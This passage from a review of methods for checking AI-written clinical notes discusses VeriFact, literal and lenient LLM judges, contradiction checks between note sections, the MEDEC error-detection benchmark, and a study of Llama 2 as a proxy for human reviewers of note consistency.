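VeriFact, from Stanford University, has had a much larger test against clinicians, but it checks hospital summaries against the patient's record instead of notes against a conversation. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe three stages:

1. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, splits the summary into statements. It does the same with the other notes in the patient's record, and the program stores the resulting facts in a database.
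2. For each statement, a search retrieves the most closely related facts, up to 50 of them.
3. The language model reads the statement beside those facts and labels it Supported, Not Supported (the record contradicts it or supports only part of it) or Not Addressed (the record does not mention it).

The test used the records of 100 patients from one Boston hospital. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) date these records to 2001 to 2012 in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, the published dataset. Each patient had two summaries of the same hospital stay, one written by a clinician and one by Llama. Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling about 13,000 statements. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label counted as correct.

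The final study, published in *NEJM AI*, found 93.2% agreement between VeriFact and the clinicians' consensus, compared with at most 88.5% between clinicians, according to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026). The 2025 version reports a nearly identical result in more detail. On Llama's summaries, VeriFact agreed with the consensus on 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single claims, while clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7% of the sentences and 88.5% of the claims.

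So VeriFact did about as well as a clinician on single claims and apparently better on sentences. But the comparison favors VeriFact, because a majority of three is steadier than any one person and so easier to agree with than a single colleague. The VeriFact figures are also the best among many settings; the published dataset lists 54 configurations.

Most of the statements in Llama's summaries were supported, and overall agreement mainly reflects those. Clinicians agreed far less on the statements that matter most to a safety check, with agreement of only 31% to 34% where at least one of the three chose Not Supported. This is partly a result of selecting statements that somebody doubted. But a two-to-one split gives an agreement of 33%, so all three can rarely have agreed that a statement was unsupported. When clinicians disagree this much about which statements are wrong, a figure of 93%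 for all statements together gives little idea of how many errors the program catches.

The result also depends on which record the note is checked against. If VeriFact checked the knee note, it would label "left knee pain" Not Addressed unless an earlier note mentioned the knee. It would also treat an old mistake in the record as true. It therefore cannot replace a check against the transcript, but it could catch something that such a check would miss, such as an allergy in last year's records that the patient denied today.

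VeriFact also did worse on text written by people. Its agreement with the consensus on claims from clinicians' own summaries was 79.2%, even after the team merged the two negative labels. This was partly because the clinicians had spoken to the patient and read notes from other wards, so they knew things that were missing from the available records. Chung and colleagues expect the same to happen when a clinician edits a machine's draft. Doctors edit most scribe notes before signing, so a checker may be less accurate on the final note than on the draft.

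Splitting text into claims can introduce errors. Nearly a fifth of the sentences in the clinicians' summaries were not checkable statements, often because they were fragments or too vague. Having a language model rewrite the text as claims reduced that share to 0.4%, but the model sometimes produced nonsensical claims. One summary listed several tests and the conditions they had ruled out, and from this the model derived the claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes.

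### Is an unspoken diagnosis an error?

A factuality metric needs a rule for terms the scribe has inferred from the patient's words, and the choice of rule can change the result by a factor of four. Suppose a patient mentions her "sugar problems" and the scribe writes "diabetes". On a literal reading, "diabetes" is an addition because nobody said it. Doctors routinely translate patients' words this way, and most would accept the term. But the patient may have meant only that her blood sugar was slightly raised at her last test.

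Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Beyond Literal Summarization*. They work at Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software and so benefits from low error rates. They had a language model write SOAP notes from 100 anonymised transcripts, then had an LLM judge check every claim under two sets of instructions. Under the literal instructions, the judge had to flag any claim that nobody had directly stated. Under the lenient ones, it had to accept paraphrases, standard clinical phrases and any inference a trained clinician would reasonably draw. The judge flagged 35.2% of claims on average under the literal instructions and 9.1% under the lenient ones. Human annotators flagged 10.4%.

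The argument for leniency is that clinical notes are supposed to include interpretation. A doctor who hears about burning stomach pain after meals, months of daily ibuprofen and relief from antacids will write down a probable ulcer without saying so aloud. If developers train scribes against a metric that penalizes such inferences, the scribes may produce notes that are faithful but clinically useless.

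The drop from 35.2% to 9.1% does not all come from accepting inferences, however. The literal judge rejected "emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and "lisinopril" because the patient had used its brand name, Zestril. In the example that the paper prints claim by claim, the judges disagree on ten claims, and five of those disagreements are only about medical vocabulary or drug names. Unlike the literal judge, the lenient judge could also consult a medical database and look for support in every part of the consultation. The study had no judge that accepted synonyms but rejected inferences, so it does not show how much of the drop comes from inference.

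A similar average doesn't prove that the lenient judge is right either. The judge flagged 9.1% of claims and the annotators flagged 10.4%, but they could have flagged different ones.

The paper's sample note is the best argument for a stricter reading. It gives the patient's age as 54, which nobody mentions. It records a "15 pack-year" smoking history (packs per day multiplied by years), when the patient said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years. Its plan suggests referral to a specialist and a camera examination of the stomach, neither of which the doctor proposed. The lenient judge accepted the referral as standard care. The two fabrications that both judges caught, a family history of bowel cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, are much cruder and do not appear in the sample note.

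These details are dangerous because they are plausible. A doctor who infers an ulcer has examined the patient and is responsible for the diagnosis. When a scribe adds the same diagnosis, it attributes to the doctor a conclusion the doctor may not have reached, and a busy doctor may sign the note without noticing. The next reader will then take the diagnosis for the doctor's own. In a physician's opinion piece, *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts*, Bahamonde (2026) objects that AI errors blur what was observed, inferred and verified, which a medical note should keep separate. On this view, even a reasonable inference has to be marked as an inference.

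A workable rule is to accept changes in wording, such as "nocturnal pain" for pain at night, but any diagnosis, finding or plan should be based on what somebody said. SOAPPrecision in *ASCRIBE* comes close to this, since it allows paraphrase and medical terms but penalises inferred content. However, it raises false alarms, for instance over examination findings that nobody said aloud.

Fatehi and colleagues reduce that problem by sorting unsupported claims into four categories before counting them. Two categories cover ordinary documentation practices, such as recording that a relevant symptom is absent, and the other two cover fabrications. Most of the notes that narrowly failed the accuracy threshold had no claims in the fabrication categories. The published accuracy figures therefore count only fabrications as errors and are not directly comparable with those from a stricter metric such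 as SOAPPrecision.

### Supported statements that conflict

Checking each statement against the transcript can expose an internal contradiction indirectly. If the history and the plan name different knees, and the consultation is clear that the pain is in the left one, a good checker flags "right". But it reports this as one unsupported claim in 16 and doesn't show that the history and the plan disagree.

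Real conversations are often less clear. Suppose a patient says early on that he takes no regular medicines, then remembers his blood pressure tablets when the doctor takes a reading. A scribe could write "No regular medication" in the history and "Continue amlodipine" in the plan. A line in the transcript supports each statement, so a program that checks them one at a time can pass both and give the note a precision of 1.0. The same can happen with VeriFact if two old notes in the record disagree. Longer extracts from the source may help the judge notice the patient's correction, but the program still doesn't compare the note's statements with each other.

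A factuality metric is even less able to detect an omission between sections, such as the low mood in the knee note, because the omission lowers neither precision nor recall.

Two studies suggest that this matters in practice. Brake and Schaaf found no difference in Factuality between their two note generators, although their reviewers judged one of them more consistent about the patient's age, sex and injured body part. Fatehi and colleagues added a separate LLM judge that checks whether the assessment follows from the findings, whether the plan follows from the assessment and whether each item is in its proper place. Their system rejected 62 of the small model's 250 notes. Low scores from that judge contributed to 56% of the rejections, and low factual accuracy to 5%.

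## How can a note be checked against itself?

A self-check compares a note's statements with each other instead of with a transcript, so it works on any note, including one a clinician has already edited and signed.

### Statements that cannot both be true

Most internal contradictions fall into five kinds, each with a harmless look-alike. The age and nausea contradictions below come from the instructions that Brake and Schaaf gave their reviewers. The other examples are invented.

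| Kind | Contradiction | Similar wording that is consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Age or sex | Patient is 65 in the chief complaint and 70 in the history | Patient is 65 and has had diabetes since the age of 50 |
| Body part or side | Left knee pain in the history, osteoarthritis of the right knee in the plan | Left knee pain, right knee replaced in 2019 |
| Reported and denied symptoms | "Reports nausea" and "No nausea" | "Nausea last week" and "No nausea today" |
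| Dates and doses | "Takes ramipril 5 mg" and "Continue ramipril 10 mg" | "Takes ramipril 5 mg" and "Increase ramipril to 10 mg" |
| Treatment planned and done | "Steroid injection given today" and "Book first steroid injection" | "First injection given today" and "Book second injection" |

The same faults occur in practice. *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025) includes a chest X-ray report that describes the heart size as normal and then concludes that the heart is enlarged. Another report describes a faint shadow at the base of the right lung but puts it on the left in the conclusion.

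In the clinician study by Moramarco and colleagues, one generated note recorded both no family history of bowel problems and a father with colon cancer. Across 1,140 readings of generated notes, the five clinicians mentioned contradictions 25 times in free-text comments. This count is rough because comments were optional and several clinicians may have reported the same contradiction. The notes also contained only the subjective part, so the clinicians could not find conflicts between the history and the plan.

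Contradictions are a small part of what reviewers find in commercial scribes. In *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a strict panel of language models upheld 26 of 341 suspected self-contradictions in 565 notes. The same study found a treatment recorded as delivered although the clinician had explicitly retracted it. A self-check can catch this error only if another line of the note shows that the treatment didn't happen.

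### Problems that only one section mentions

When one section omits something that another section calls for, no two statements conflict, so the checker has to judge what should be there. The history may raise a problem that the assessment and plan skip, like the low mood in the knee note. Or the plan may depend on information missing from the rest of the note, as when a patient is prescribed a new antidepressant but the history doesn't mention mood. Fox and colleagues created a test note of the second kind by deleting an examination finding that the doctor's conclusion still cited, and none of the automatic judges in their study flagged it.

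Some of these gaps are legitimate:

- At a follow-up visit, the plan may contain a lot that the history does not repeat. Brake and Schaaf told their reviewers to accept this as long as the plan was reasonable given the history.
- A patient may correct herself. If she mentions chest pain and then explains that she means heartburn after meals, the plan needs to cover only the heartburn. A note whose history still lists chest pain will look as if the plan is incomplete, but the mistake is in the history. Moramarco and colleagues' clinicians noted four cases in which a note missed a patient's correction.
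- A doctor may rightly leave a minor complaint alone, such as a cold that has nearly gone. The note alone rarely shows whether the doctor decided to do nothing or forgot. One line in the plan, "cold resolving, no action", would settle it.

A contradiction means that at least one statement in the note is wrong or out of date, but a gap between sections may accurately record what happened. A checker should therefore report the two separately and present each gap as a question for the clinician. A single score that combines them is hard to interpret.

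### Fixed rules for sex and side

The simplest checker applies fixed rules to details that have only a few possible values. For the side of the body, it works like this:

1. Find every "left", "right" and "both", and the body part that each describes.
2. Group these by body part.
3. Flag the note if the same body part appears with different sides.

The knee note has "left knee" in the history and "right knee" in the plan, so the rule flags it. To check the patient's sex, the program collects words such as "woman", "he" and "her", drops those that refer to relatives, and flags the note if the remaining words indicate both sexes.

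Rules take very little computation, give the same result every time and identify the exact words in conflict. But they can also flag consistent notes. The side rule would flag a note about a patient whose right knee was replaced in 2019, and a sex rule would do the same if it failed to recognise "her brother" as another person. Rules that compare doses are even less reliable, since a dose that differs between the history and the plan is often a change of treatment.

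The details are harder to find than to compare, so some newer systems use a language model to find them. *RadMatch* (2026) uses a model to extract and match the findings of two radiology reports, then compares them with fixed rules. Opposite status, such as a finding that is present in one report and absent in the other, is a major error. A difference in side is major if both findings are abnormal and minor if both are routine. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) uses similar rules for numbers, negations and dates, and adds one for clinical states that cannot occur together.

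Both systems compare two documents, either a report with a reference report or a summary with the patient's record. To use them on a single note, a developer would have to treat the history and the plan as the two documents and add rules that allow legitimate differences, such as a new dose.

### Comparing every pair of statements

Rules find only the conflicts that somebody thought of in advance. An entailment model can look for any conflict:

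1. Split the history, and the assessment and plan, into single statements.
2. Pair every history statement with every statement from the assessment and plan.
3. Run the model on each pair to get a probability of contradiction.
4. Flag the note if any pair scores above a threshold.

This could catch the conflict between "No regular medication" and "Continue amlodipine", which a transcript check can miss.

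The trouble is the number of comparisons. A history of 20 statements and an assessment and plan of 10 make 200 pairs. Suppose the model wrongly reports a contradiction in 2% of sound pairs, and that its errors are independent. Then

chance of at least one false flag = 1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.98

If errors were independent, about 98% of sound notes would get at least one false flag, and the average sound note would get four. Real errors probably cluster, because one awkward sentence appears in 10 or 20 pairs. Fewer notes would then get a false flag, but the average would still be four. To keep false flags to 10% of sound notes with independent errors, the model could wrongly flag only about one sound pair in 1,900.

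Even 2% may be optimistic, since the general-purpose entailment model that Xie and colleagues tested misclassified 18% of medical sentence pairs. Those pairs were harder than most pairs in a note, though, because most sentences in a note are unrelated to each other. Glover and colleagues also found that using the probability of contradiction made their factuality scores less accurate.

If comparing only statements on the same subject leaves 20 pairs, the share of sound notes with a false flag falls from 98% to 33%. Rechecking every flagged pair with a second model instead would cut the 98% to about 8% if the two models' errors were independent, but models often make the same mistakes. The second model would also miss some of the real contradictions that the first one found.

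Pairwise comparison cannot detect omissions between sections. If a note records "Low mood" and "No fall" but its plan covers only the knee, neither finding implies or contradicts any line of the plan. Only the low mood needs a plan, but an entailment model cannot tell the two cases apart.

### One narrow question at a time

An LLM judge can read the whole note and answer one question about it. Brake and Schaaf's procedure has four steps:

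1. Choose one criterion, such as whether the patient's age is the same throughout.
2. Define it, with examples. Their definition counts a note as consistent if the age appears only once, and a worked example tells the model not to calculate an age from other dates, such as that of an operation.
3. Give the model the note, without the transcript, and ask for a verdict on that criterion.
4. Start again with an empty context for the next criterion, so that one answer cannot influence another.

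One evaluation used four criteria: age, sex, body part and whether the sections are coherent with each other. If each question had a 2% false-alarm rate and the questions were independent, four of them would flag about 8% of sound notes, compared with 98% for 200 pairs of sentences. But a question about a whole note is harder than one about two sentences, so the rate per question may well be higher. The definition can also state exceptions in ordinary language, including the one for follow-up visits, which would be difficult to write as a fixed rule.

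Radiology reports suit this method because their conclusion should follow from their findings section. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) asks the model only whether the conclusion is consistent with the findings. A longer version of the instructions lists errors to look for, including the wrong side, site or severity. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (2025) first has a model separate the findings from the conclusion. It then asks for errors that can be identified without the images, such as conflicting sides or measurements, and requires the model to cite the wrong statement, which lets a reader check each flag quickly.

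### Scoring one section against another

Fatehi and colleagues turned questions of this kind into a structural fidelity score. Their LLM judge gives a note 0 to 3 points each for how well the assessment fits the findings, how well the plan fits the assessment, and how well items are sorted into the right sections. The score is the total divided by 9. A note needs at least 0.60 to pass, which in practice means 6 points.

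On 250 synthetic consultations, GPT-4.1's notes averaged 0.843 and the much smaller model's averaged 0.778. The collection's own reference notes averaged 0.873, and 96% of them passed. The reference notes scoring highest is encouraging, but no clinician checked the judge's scores.

The formula can miss contradictions in two ways. A note that gets 3, 3 and 0 scores 0.67 and passes, even if the zero means that its plan has nothing to do with its assessment. None of the three scales compares the patient's history with the assessment or plan, so they do not cover the conflict between left and right or the unaddressed low mood in the knee note.

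Repeated revision did not raise the score either. Over up to five rounds, the small model's critical additions dropped from 26 to 6, but its average structural fidelity also fell, from 0.803 to 0.777. When adding missing facts, the model sometimes put them in the wrong section or copied parts of the plan into the assessment.

### MEDEC: finding one error with no source to consult

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) describes the public test set that has produced the largest body of evidence on checking a clinical text without a source. Each of its 3,848 texts is either correct or contains one planted error in the diagnosis, management, treatment, disease-causing organism or choice of drug. The checker must decide whether a text contains an error and, if so, which sentence it is in.

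Most of the texts (3,360) come from medical exam questions, with a wrong answer written into the case. One describes a young man who collapses during a baseball game and has signs of a thickened heart muscle, but gives the diagnosis as a narrowed heart valve. Spotting the error takes medical knowledge, and the rest of the text makes the diagnosis unlikely without ruling it out.

The other 488 texts are real notes from three hospital systems at the University of Washington. Medical students planted errors in half of them, and each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note. These texts come closest to testing for internal contradictions.

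Two doctors checked 569 of the 925 test texts for errors. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, later ran GPT-5 on all 925. The table gives the share each checker classified correctly. About half the texts contain an error, so guessing would score about 0.50.

| Checker | Exam-derived texts | Real notes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
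| Doctor 1 | 0.813 | 0.760 | 0.796 |
| Doctor 2 | 0.689 | 0.772 | 0.716 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 0.675 | 0.750 | 0.702 |
| o1-preview (2024) | 0.729 | 0.576 | 0.675 |
| GPT-5, standard instructions | 0.720 | 0.576 | 0.669 |
| GPT-5, optimised instructions | 0.816 | 0.729 | 0.785 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview have nearly the same accuracy but behave very differently. The recall that Ben Abacha and colleagues report for each error type implies that o1-preview flagged 95% of the faulty texts and 62% of the sound ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 63% and 22%. A doctor would find o1-preview's warnings much more tiresome because it raises so many more false alarms.

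Myles and colleagues reduced this over-flagging with software that rewrote the instructions. A second copy of GPT-5 read the mistakes made on practice texts and proposed new wording, and the software kept the versions that scored best. The best-scoring instructions told the model to be conservative and to accept reasonable alternatives in treatment. They raised accuracy on the real notes from 0.576 to 0.729, although the practice texts all came from exams.

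In *MedGuards* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model check each text separately, and a third settles any disagreement. The system scored 0.770 overall and picked the right sentence in 71.6% of cases.

With optimised instructions, GPT-5 matches the better of the two doctors on the exam-derived texts and does much better than the other, but it does slightly worse than both on the real notes. The doctors read only part of the test set, so differences of a few points mean little. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and newer models may do better.

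### Can a model tell a faulty note from its corrected twin?

Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, used a stricter test. Most faulty texts in MEDEC and similar collections have a corrected version that differs by one sentence. The model reads each text separately, and a pair counts as a success only if the model flags the faulty version and passes the corrected one. Random guessing succeeds on 25% of pairs.

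Of 15 openly available models, 13 averaged below 25% across four test sets in English, Chinese and Japanese. The worst, Gemma 3-4B, flagged 94% of the faulty texts and 93% of the sound ones, and got both texts right in only 4.6% of pairs. GPT-5 mini, a smaller commercial model, scored 42.3% on MEDEC's exam-derived texts, compared with 24.3% for the best open model.

F1 did not reveal the problem. A program that flags every text has an F1 of 0.67 when half the texts are faulty. On the exam-derived texts, the three open models with the highest F1 were the three that got the fewest pairs right. F1 scores on *MedRECT* (2025), a Japanese and English test, need the same caution. They ranged from 0.558 to 0.795 across models. *MedRECT* also measures how often a model picks out the sentence with the error, which is harder to inflate by flagging everything. That rate ranged from 35.4% to 83.7%.

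When the weak models flagged both versions of an exam-derived pair, they still cited the erroneous sentence in the faulty version about 70% of the time. Zhang and Beheshti conclude that such models might pre-select passages for a human reviewer but should not check notes alone.

*MedErrBench* (2026), a later test in English, Arabic and Chinese, criticizes MEDEC for covering only one language and too few kinds of error. MEDEC's five error types do not include a wrong side of the body, a wrong age, a denied symptom, a treatment recorded as both planned and done, or an omission between sections. A good MEDEC score is therefore only indirect evidence that a model can find the contradictions in the first table of this section.

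### A consistent note can still be wrong

A note can be internally consistent and still be inaccurate. If the scribe had written "right knee" in every section of the knee note, checking the note against itself would not have revealed the error, and the physiotherapist would have treated the wrong knee. The PDQI-9, a nine-item rating scale for clinical notes, has a separate item for internal consistency.

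A self-check also needs a fact to appear at least twice or to bear on another statement. Fox and colleagues mapped where 1,791 facts appeared in corrected notes and found that 68% appeared in only one place. Important facts were repeated more often. Among the critical details that a scribe could plausibly get wrong, 51.6% appeared more than once. For the rest, the note may contain nothing that contradicts a wrong value. A self-check also can't detect a penicillin allergy that is missing from the note altogether.

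How the software writes a note can make errors harder to see. Brake and Schaaf found that notes became more consistent when the software had the earlier sections as input while writing each new one. One reason may be that later sections repeat what earlier ones contain, including any errors.

Suppose scribe software names the wrong side of the body in 2% of sections, and that each of 10,000 notes names the side once in the history and once in the plan. If the software writes the two sections separately and its errors are independent, 392 notes will contradict themselves and 4 will have the wrong side in both places. If it always copies the side from the history into the plan, no note will contradict itself, but 200 will have the wrong side in both places. Copying therefore reduces the number of notes with an error from 396 to 200, but increases the number that a self-check cannot catch from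 4 to 200.

Real scribes fall between these two cases. A later section can depart from an earlier one, and two sections written separately can share an error if the speech recogniser misheard "left" as "right". A developer who reports that a new design makes notes more consistent should therefore also report how many of the notes' statements match the consultation.

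## Can readers and a language model spot contradictions between the history and the assessment?

In 2024 Brake and Schaaf gave the same 80 machine-written notes to five people and a language model, and asked whether each note was internally consistent. As far as they knew, nobody had tested a language model on such specific questions about clinical notes before. The model was Llama 2, which is now several generations old, so its scores are out of date. The study is still useful because its tables are detailed enough to show how many faults the model found. The reviewers also disagreed about what makes a note consistent.

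### One model or three

Brake and Schaaf, of the healthcare technology company Solventum, began their study by comparing two ways to write a note. They trained PEGASUS-X, a summarisation model, on 9,800 consultations that doctors had recorded for human scribes. In one design, a single model wrote the chief complaint, the history of present illness, and the assessment and plan in one pass. In the other, three models each wrote one section from the transcript alone. If the conversation left the patient's sex unclear, the separate models might write "she" in the history and "he" in the plan. The single model had its own history as input when it wrote the plan, so they expected it to contradict itself less often.

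A software setting meant to stop the models from repeating themselves affected the results. It barred them from writing any sequence of five tokens twice in the same output. "Patient has fractured left fibula" belongs in both the history and the plan, but only the separate models could write it in both, because each section was its own output.

With this setting, ROUGE and Factuality (the entailment score that compares a draft with its reference note) slightly favoured the separate models.

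| Text | Writer | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole note | Single model | 58.5 | 43.1 | 63.6 |
| Whole note | Separate models | 59.5 | 45.1 | 64.7 |
| Assessment and plan | Single model | 50.2 | 42.3 | 69.4 |
| Assessment and plan | Separate models | 52.4 | 45.3 | 72.2 |

The two designs performed almost equally on the history. The gap was widest in the assessment and plan, where a ban on repeating earlier text would do the most harm.

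The study's main result, a ROUGE difference of less than 1% and no difference in Factuality, comes from a second run that allowed longer repeats. The published figures for that run look doubtful because the single model's five scores for the whole note are identical to the separate models' scores from the first run. A copying error seems more likely than coincidence. If there was one, the figures do not show that the gap closed. The reviewers read only notes from the first run, so an error in the second run's figures would not affect their results.

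### What the five reviewers found

The 80 notes came from 40 consultations, with one note from each design per consultation. The reviewers, three medical experts and two non-experts, saw one note at a time, in random order, without the transcript or the reference note. For each note they answered four yes-or-no questions: whether the patient's age, sex (the paper calls it gender) and injured body part stayed the same throughout, and whether the sections were coherent with one another. The table gives the percentage of notes that passed.

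| Reviewers | Writer | Age | Sex | Body part | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts | Single model | 99.2 | 98.3 | 99.2 | 70.8 |
| Three experts | Separate models | 95.0 | 95.8 | 90.0 | 75.0 |
| Two non-experts | Single model | 100.0 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 63.8 |
| Two non-experts | Separate models | 95.0 | 95.0 | 85.0 | 58.8 |
| All five | Single model | 99.5 | 98.0 | 96.5 | 68.0 |
| All five | Separate models | 95.0 | 95.5 | 88.0 | 68.5 |

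Both groups found the single model's notes more consistent on age, sex and body part. The gap was widest for body part, at 96.5% for the single model and 88.0% for the separate models. A developer who looked only at ROUGE and Factuality would have chosen the separate models, despite their less consistent notes.

These differences rest on very few notes. By majority verdict, the single model got the body part wrong in one note out of 40 and the separate models in four. If the two designs were equally reliable, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Adding the faults in age and sex gives 2 against 8, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. The ban on repetition may also have helped the single model, because a detail that appears only once cannot conflict with itself, but it would not have stopped the model from repeating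 short phrases such as "left knee".

### How far the reviewers agreed

Pass rates do not show whether the reviewers failed the same notes. Brake and Schaaf measured that with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. It takes four steps:

1. For each note, find the share of pairs of reviewers who gave the same verdict. Five reviewers make ten pairs, so a note that four pass and one fails scores 6/10.
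2. Average this share over all the notes to get the observed agreement.
3. Square the overall share of "pass" verdicts, square the share of "fail" verdicts and add the two to get the chance agreement.
4. Put the two figures into the usual formula for kappa.

On coherence, the five reviewers passed 68.25% of the notes, so

chance agreement = 0.6825² + 0.3175² ≈ 0.57

The published kappa of 0.18 then implies that two reviewers picked at random gave the same verdict on about 64% of the notes. Random verdicts with the same pass rate would have matched on 57%.

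| Reviewers | Age | Sex | Body part | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| Two non-experts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| All five | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The paper also has a table of "percentage agreement", with high figures such as 97.25% for age and 92.25% for body part. Every figure equals the average of the two pass rates in the table above. For the experts on coherence, for example, (70.83 + 75.00) / 2 = 72.92. The table therefore shows how often reviewers answered "consistent" and does not measure whether they agreed. Five reviewers who each failed a different tenth of the notes would score 90%, although no two of them had failed the same note.

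The non-experts judged consistency of age and sex more accurately than the experts did. Brake and Schaaf reread the notes on which reviewers had disagreed about age or sex and found that the majority had been right every time. Given that, only one pattern of mistakes fits the published pass rates and kappas. The two non-experts made no mistakes, while the three experts together made seven in 480 verdicts, of which four were missed contradictions and three were false alarms. Noticing that a patient is 65 in one line and 70 in another takes attention more than medical knowledge.

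Seven mistakes in 480 verdicts were enough to bring the experts' kappa down to 0.56. When nearly every note passes, chance agreement is already very high, so each mistake lowers kappa a lot. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, where two examiners graded the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide which dogs could breed. The examiners agreed on 88% of the eyes, but kappa was only 0.18 because almost all the dogs passed. When the researchers changed the data so that both verdicts were about equally common, the same 88% gave a kappa of 0.77. In *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, reviewers gave 87.3% of notes identical ratings for internal consistency, but kappa was −0.05.

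Kowalska and colleagues suggest also reporting agreement on each verdict separately, which is more informative when faults are rare. On body part, the two non-experts gave 18 "fail" verdicts between them but both failed the same note only three times, so 6 of the 18 verdicts (33%) matched. Some of the disagreement came from unclear cases, such as a note with "left foot pain" in the chief complaint and "left big toe pain" in the history, which some reviewers counted as a contradiction and others did not.

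### Two readings of "coherent"

Coherence was the only question about how the plan relates to the history, and it had the least agreement. The instructions gave reviewers reason to look for both relevance and contradiction. If the history is about depression, the plan should contain something related to depression, but it may also contain extra material as long as it does not contradict the history.

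Brake and Schaaf talked to the reviewers afterwards and learned that two of the three medical experts had failed a note if its plan didn't address something in the history, such as a postnasal drip. The third expert and both non-experts had looked only for contradictions.

The three reviewers who looked for contradictions preferred the single model, and the two who looked for missing content preferred the separate models. The overall scores of 68.0% and 68.5% are close only because these preferences cancelled out. The ban on repetition may partly explain why the two reviewers preferred the separate models, since it could have kept the single model from carrying a problem from the history into the plan.

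The two readings do not fully explain the low kappa, however. The two experts who looked for missing content had a moderate kappa of 0.45, but the two non-experts, who also shared a reading, had a kappa of only 0.16. The non-experts' pass rates imply that they both failed the same 15 notes and disagreed on another 32.

The non-experts also failed about 39% of the notes, far more than a search for contradictions alone should produce. The experts failed 27%, even though two of the three also counted missing content. The non-experts were probably marking down plans that they thought did not fit the history, which is hard to judge without medical training. Telling all five reviewers to look only for contradictions might therefore have raised agreement less than hoped.

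### How many faults did Llama 2 find?

Llama 2 is a family of language models that Meta released for anyone to download. The main results come from its largest version, which has 70 billion parameters. Brake and Schaaf gave the model the same 80 notes, also without the transcript or the reference note, and asked it the four questions in separate prompts. They tried prompts with zero to three worked examples and compared each answer with the majority verdict of the five reviewers.

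Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, here the model and the majority verdict. It uses the same formula as before, but chance agreement comes from each rater's own pass rate:

chance agreement = (share A passes × share B passes) + (share A fails × share B fails)

The published pass rates and kappas are enough to work out how many faults the model caught. For age, the majority failed 2 of the 80 notes, and Llama 2 with two examples failed 3. That gives

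chance agreement = (78/80 × 77/80) + (2/80 × 3/80) = 0.939

If the model's three flags included both real faults, the two raters agreed on 79 notes out of 80, or 0.9875, so

kappa = (0.9875 − 0.9394) / (1 − 0.9394) = 0.79

This is the published value. If the model had flagged only one of the real faults, kappa would have been 0.38, so the model caught both age faults and raised one false alarm.

The same method gives the other counts. Each cell shows the number of faults caught, with false alarms in brackets. The last column gives these counts for one medical expert, picked at random, whose verdicts the study also compared with the majority's.

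| Question | Faults by majority verdict | Llama 2, no examples | Llama 2, one example | Llama 2, two examples | One medical expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 2 | 1 (0) | 2 (16) | 2 (1) | 2 (1) |
| Sex | 3 | 3 (1) | 3 (24) | 3 (0) | 1 (0) |
| Body part | 5 | 2 (7) | 5 (37) | 1 (0) | 5 (2) |
| Coherence | 20 | 10 (8) | 19 (39) | 0 (0) | unclear, kappa 0.58 |

The abstract reports kappas of 0.79 for age, 1.00 for sex and 0.32 for body part, all from the prompts with two examples. It leaves out coherence, for which the same prompts gave a kappa of 0 because the model passed every note. The model still matched the readers' majority judgment on 60 of the 80 notes.

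The number of examples given to the model had a large effect. When there was only one, it was always a consistent note. For age, that example gave the patient's age only once and came with an explanation that this made it consistent, and the model then tended to fail notes that gave the age more than once. On coherence, it failed 58 of the 80 notes. With two examples, one consistent and one inconsistent, the model became very lenient. With three, it passed every note on age, body part and coherence, but still found all three inconsistencies in the patient's sex.

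The coherence results are also hard to interpret because Llama 2 and most of the reviewers applied different criteria. The prompt told Llama 2 to fail a note if any condition in the history was "never addressed" in the plan. Two of the five reviewers read the question the same way, but the other three looked only for contradictions, and the model was scored against the majority verdict. Some of the eight false alarms without examples may be notes that those two reviewers had also failed. The study does not compare the model with them alone, so it does not show how well the model followed its instruction.

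### Could it stand in for the reviewers?

Brake and Schaaf concluded that Llama 2 can be "a valuable proxy for human evaluation in specific evaluation criteria", and that this supports using it on collections too large for people to read.

The results for age and sex partly support them. Given two examples, the model matched the expert on age and did better on sex, where the expert missed two of the three faults. The expert had an advantage in this comparison because their own vote counted towards the majority.

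A checker that misses some faults can still be useful for comparing two systems. Given two examples, Llama 2 failed more of the separate models' notes than the single model's on age, sex and body part, as the reviewers did. The test set had 543 consultations, enough for 1,086 notes with one from each design. Checking that many notes could help to show whether the gap between the designs was real, provided the checker missed about the same share of faults in each.

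But two age faults and three sex faults are far too few to establish reliability. Finding all three sex faults is compatible with a true detection rate from about 29% to 100%. If the model had missed one of the two age faults and still raised its false alarm, its kappa for age would have been 0.49 instead of 0.79.

Brake and Schaaf also repeated the test with a copy of the same model compressed from 16 to 8 bits per parameter. With two examples, the compressed copy found one of the three faults involving the patient's sex, and the kappa dropped from 1.00 to 0.49. Without examples, it found 4 of the 20 coherence faults instead of 10. The versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters mostly scored close to zero, perhaps partly because the prompts were written for the largest one.

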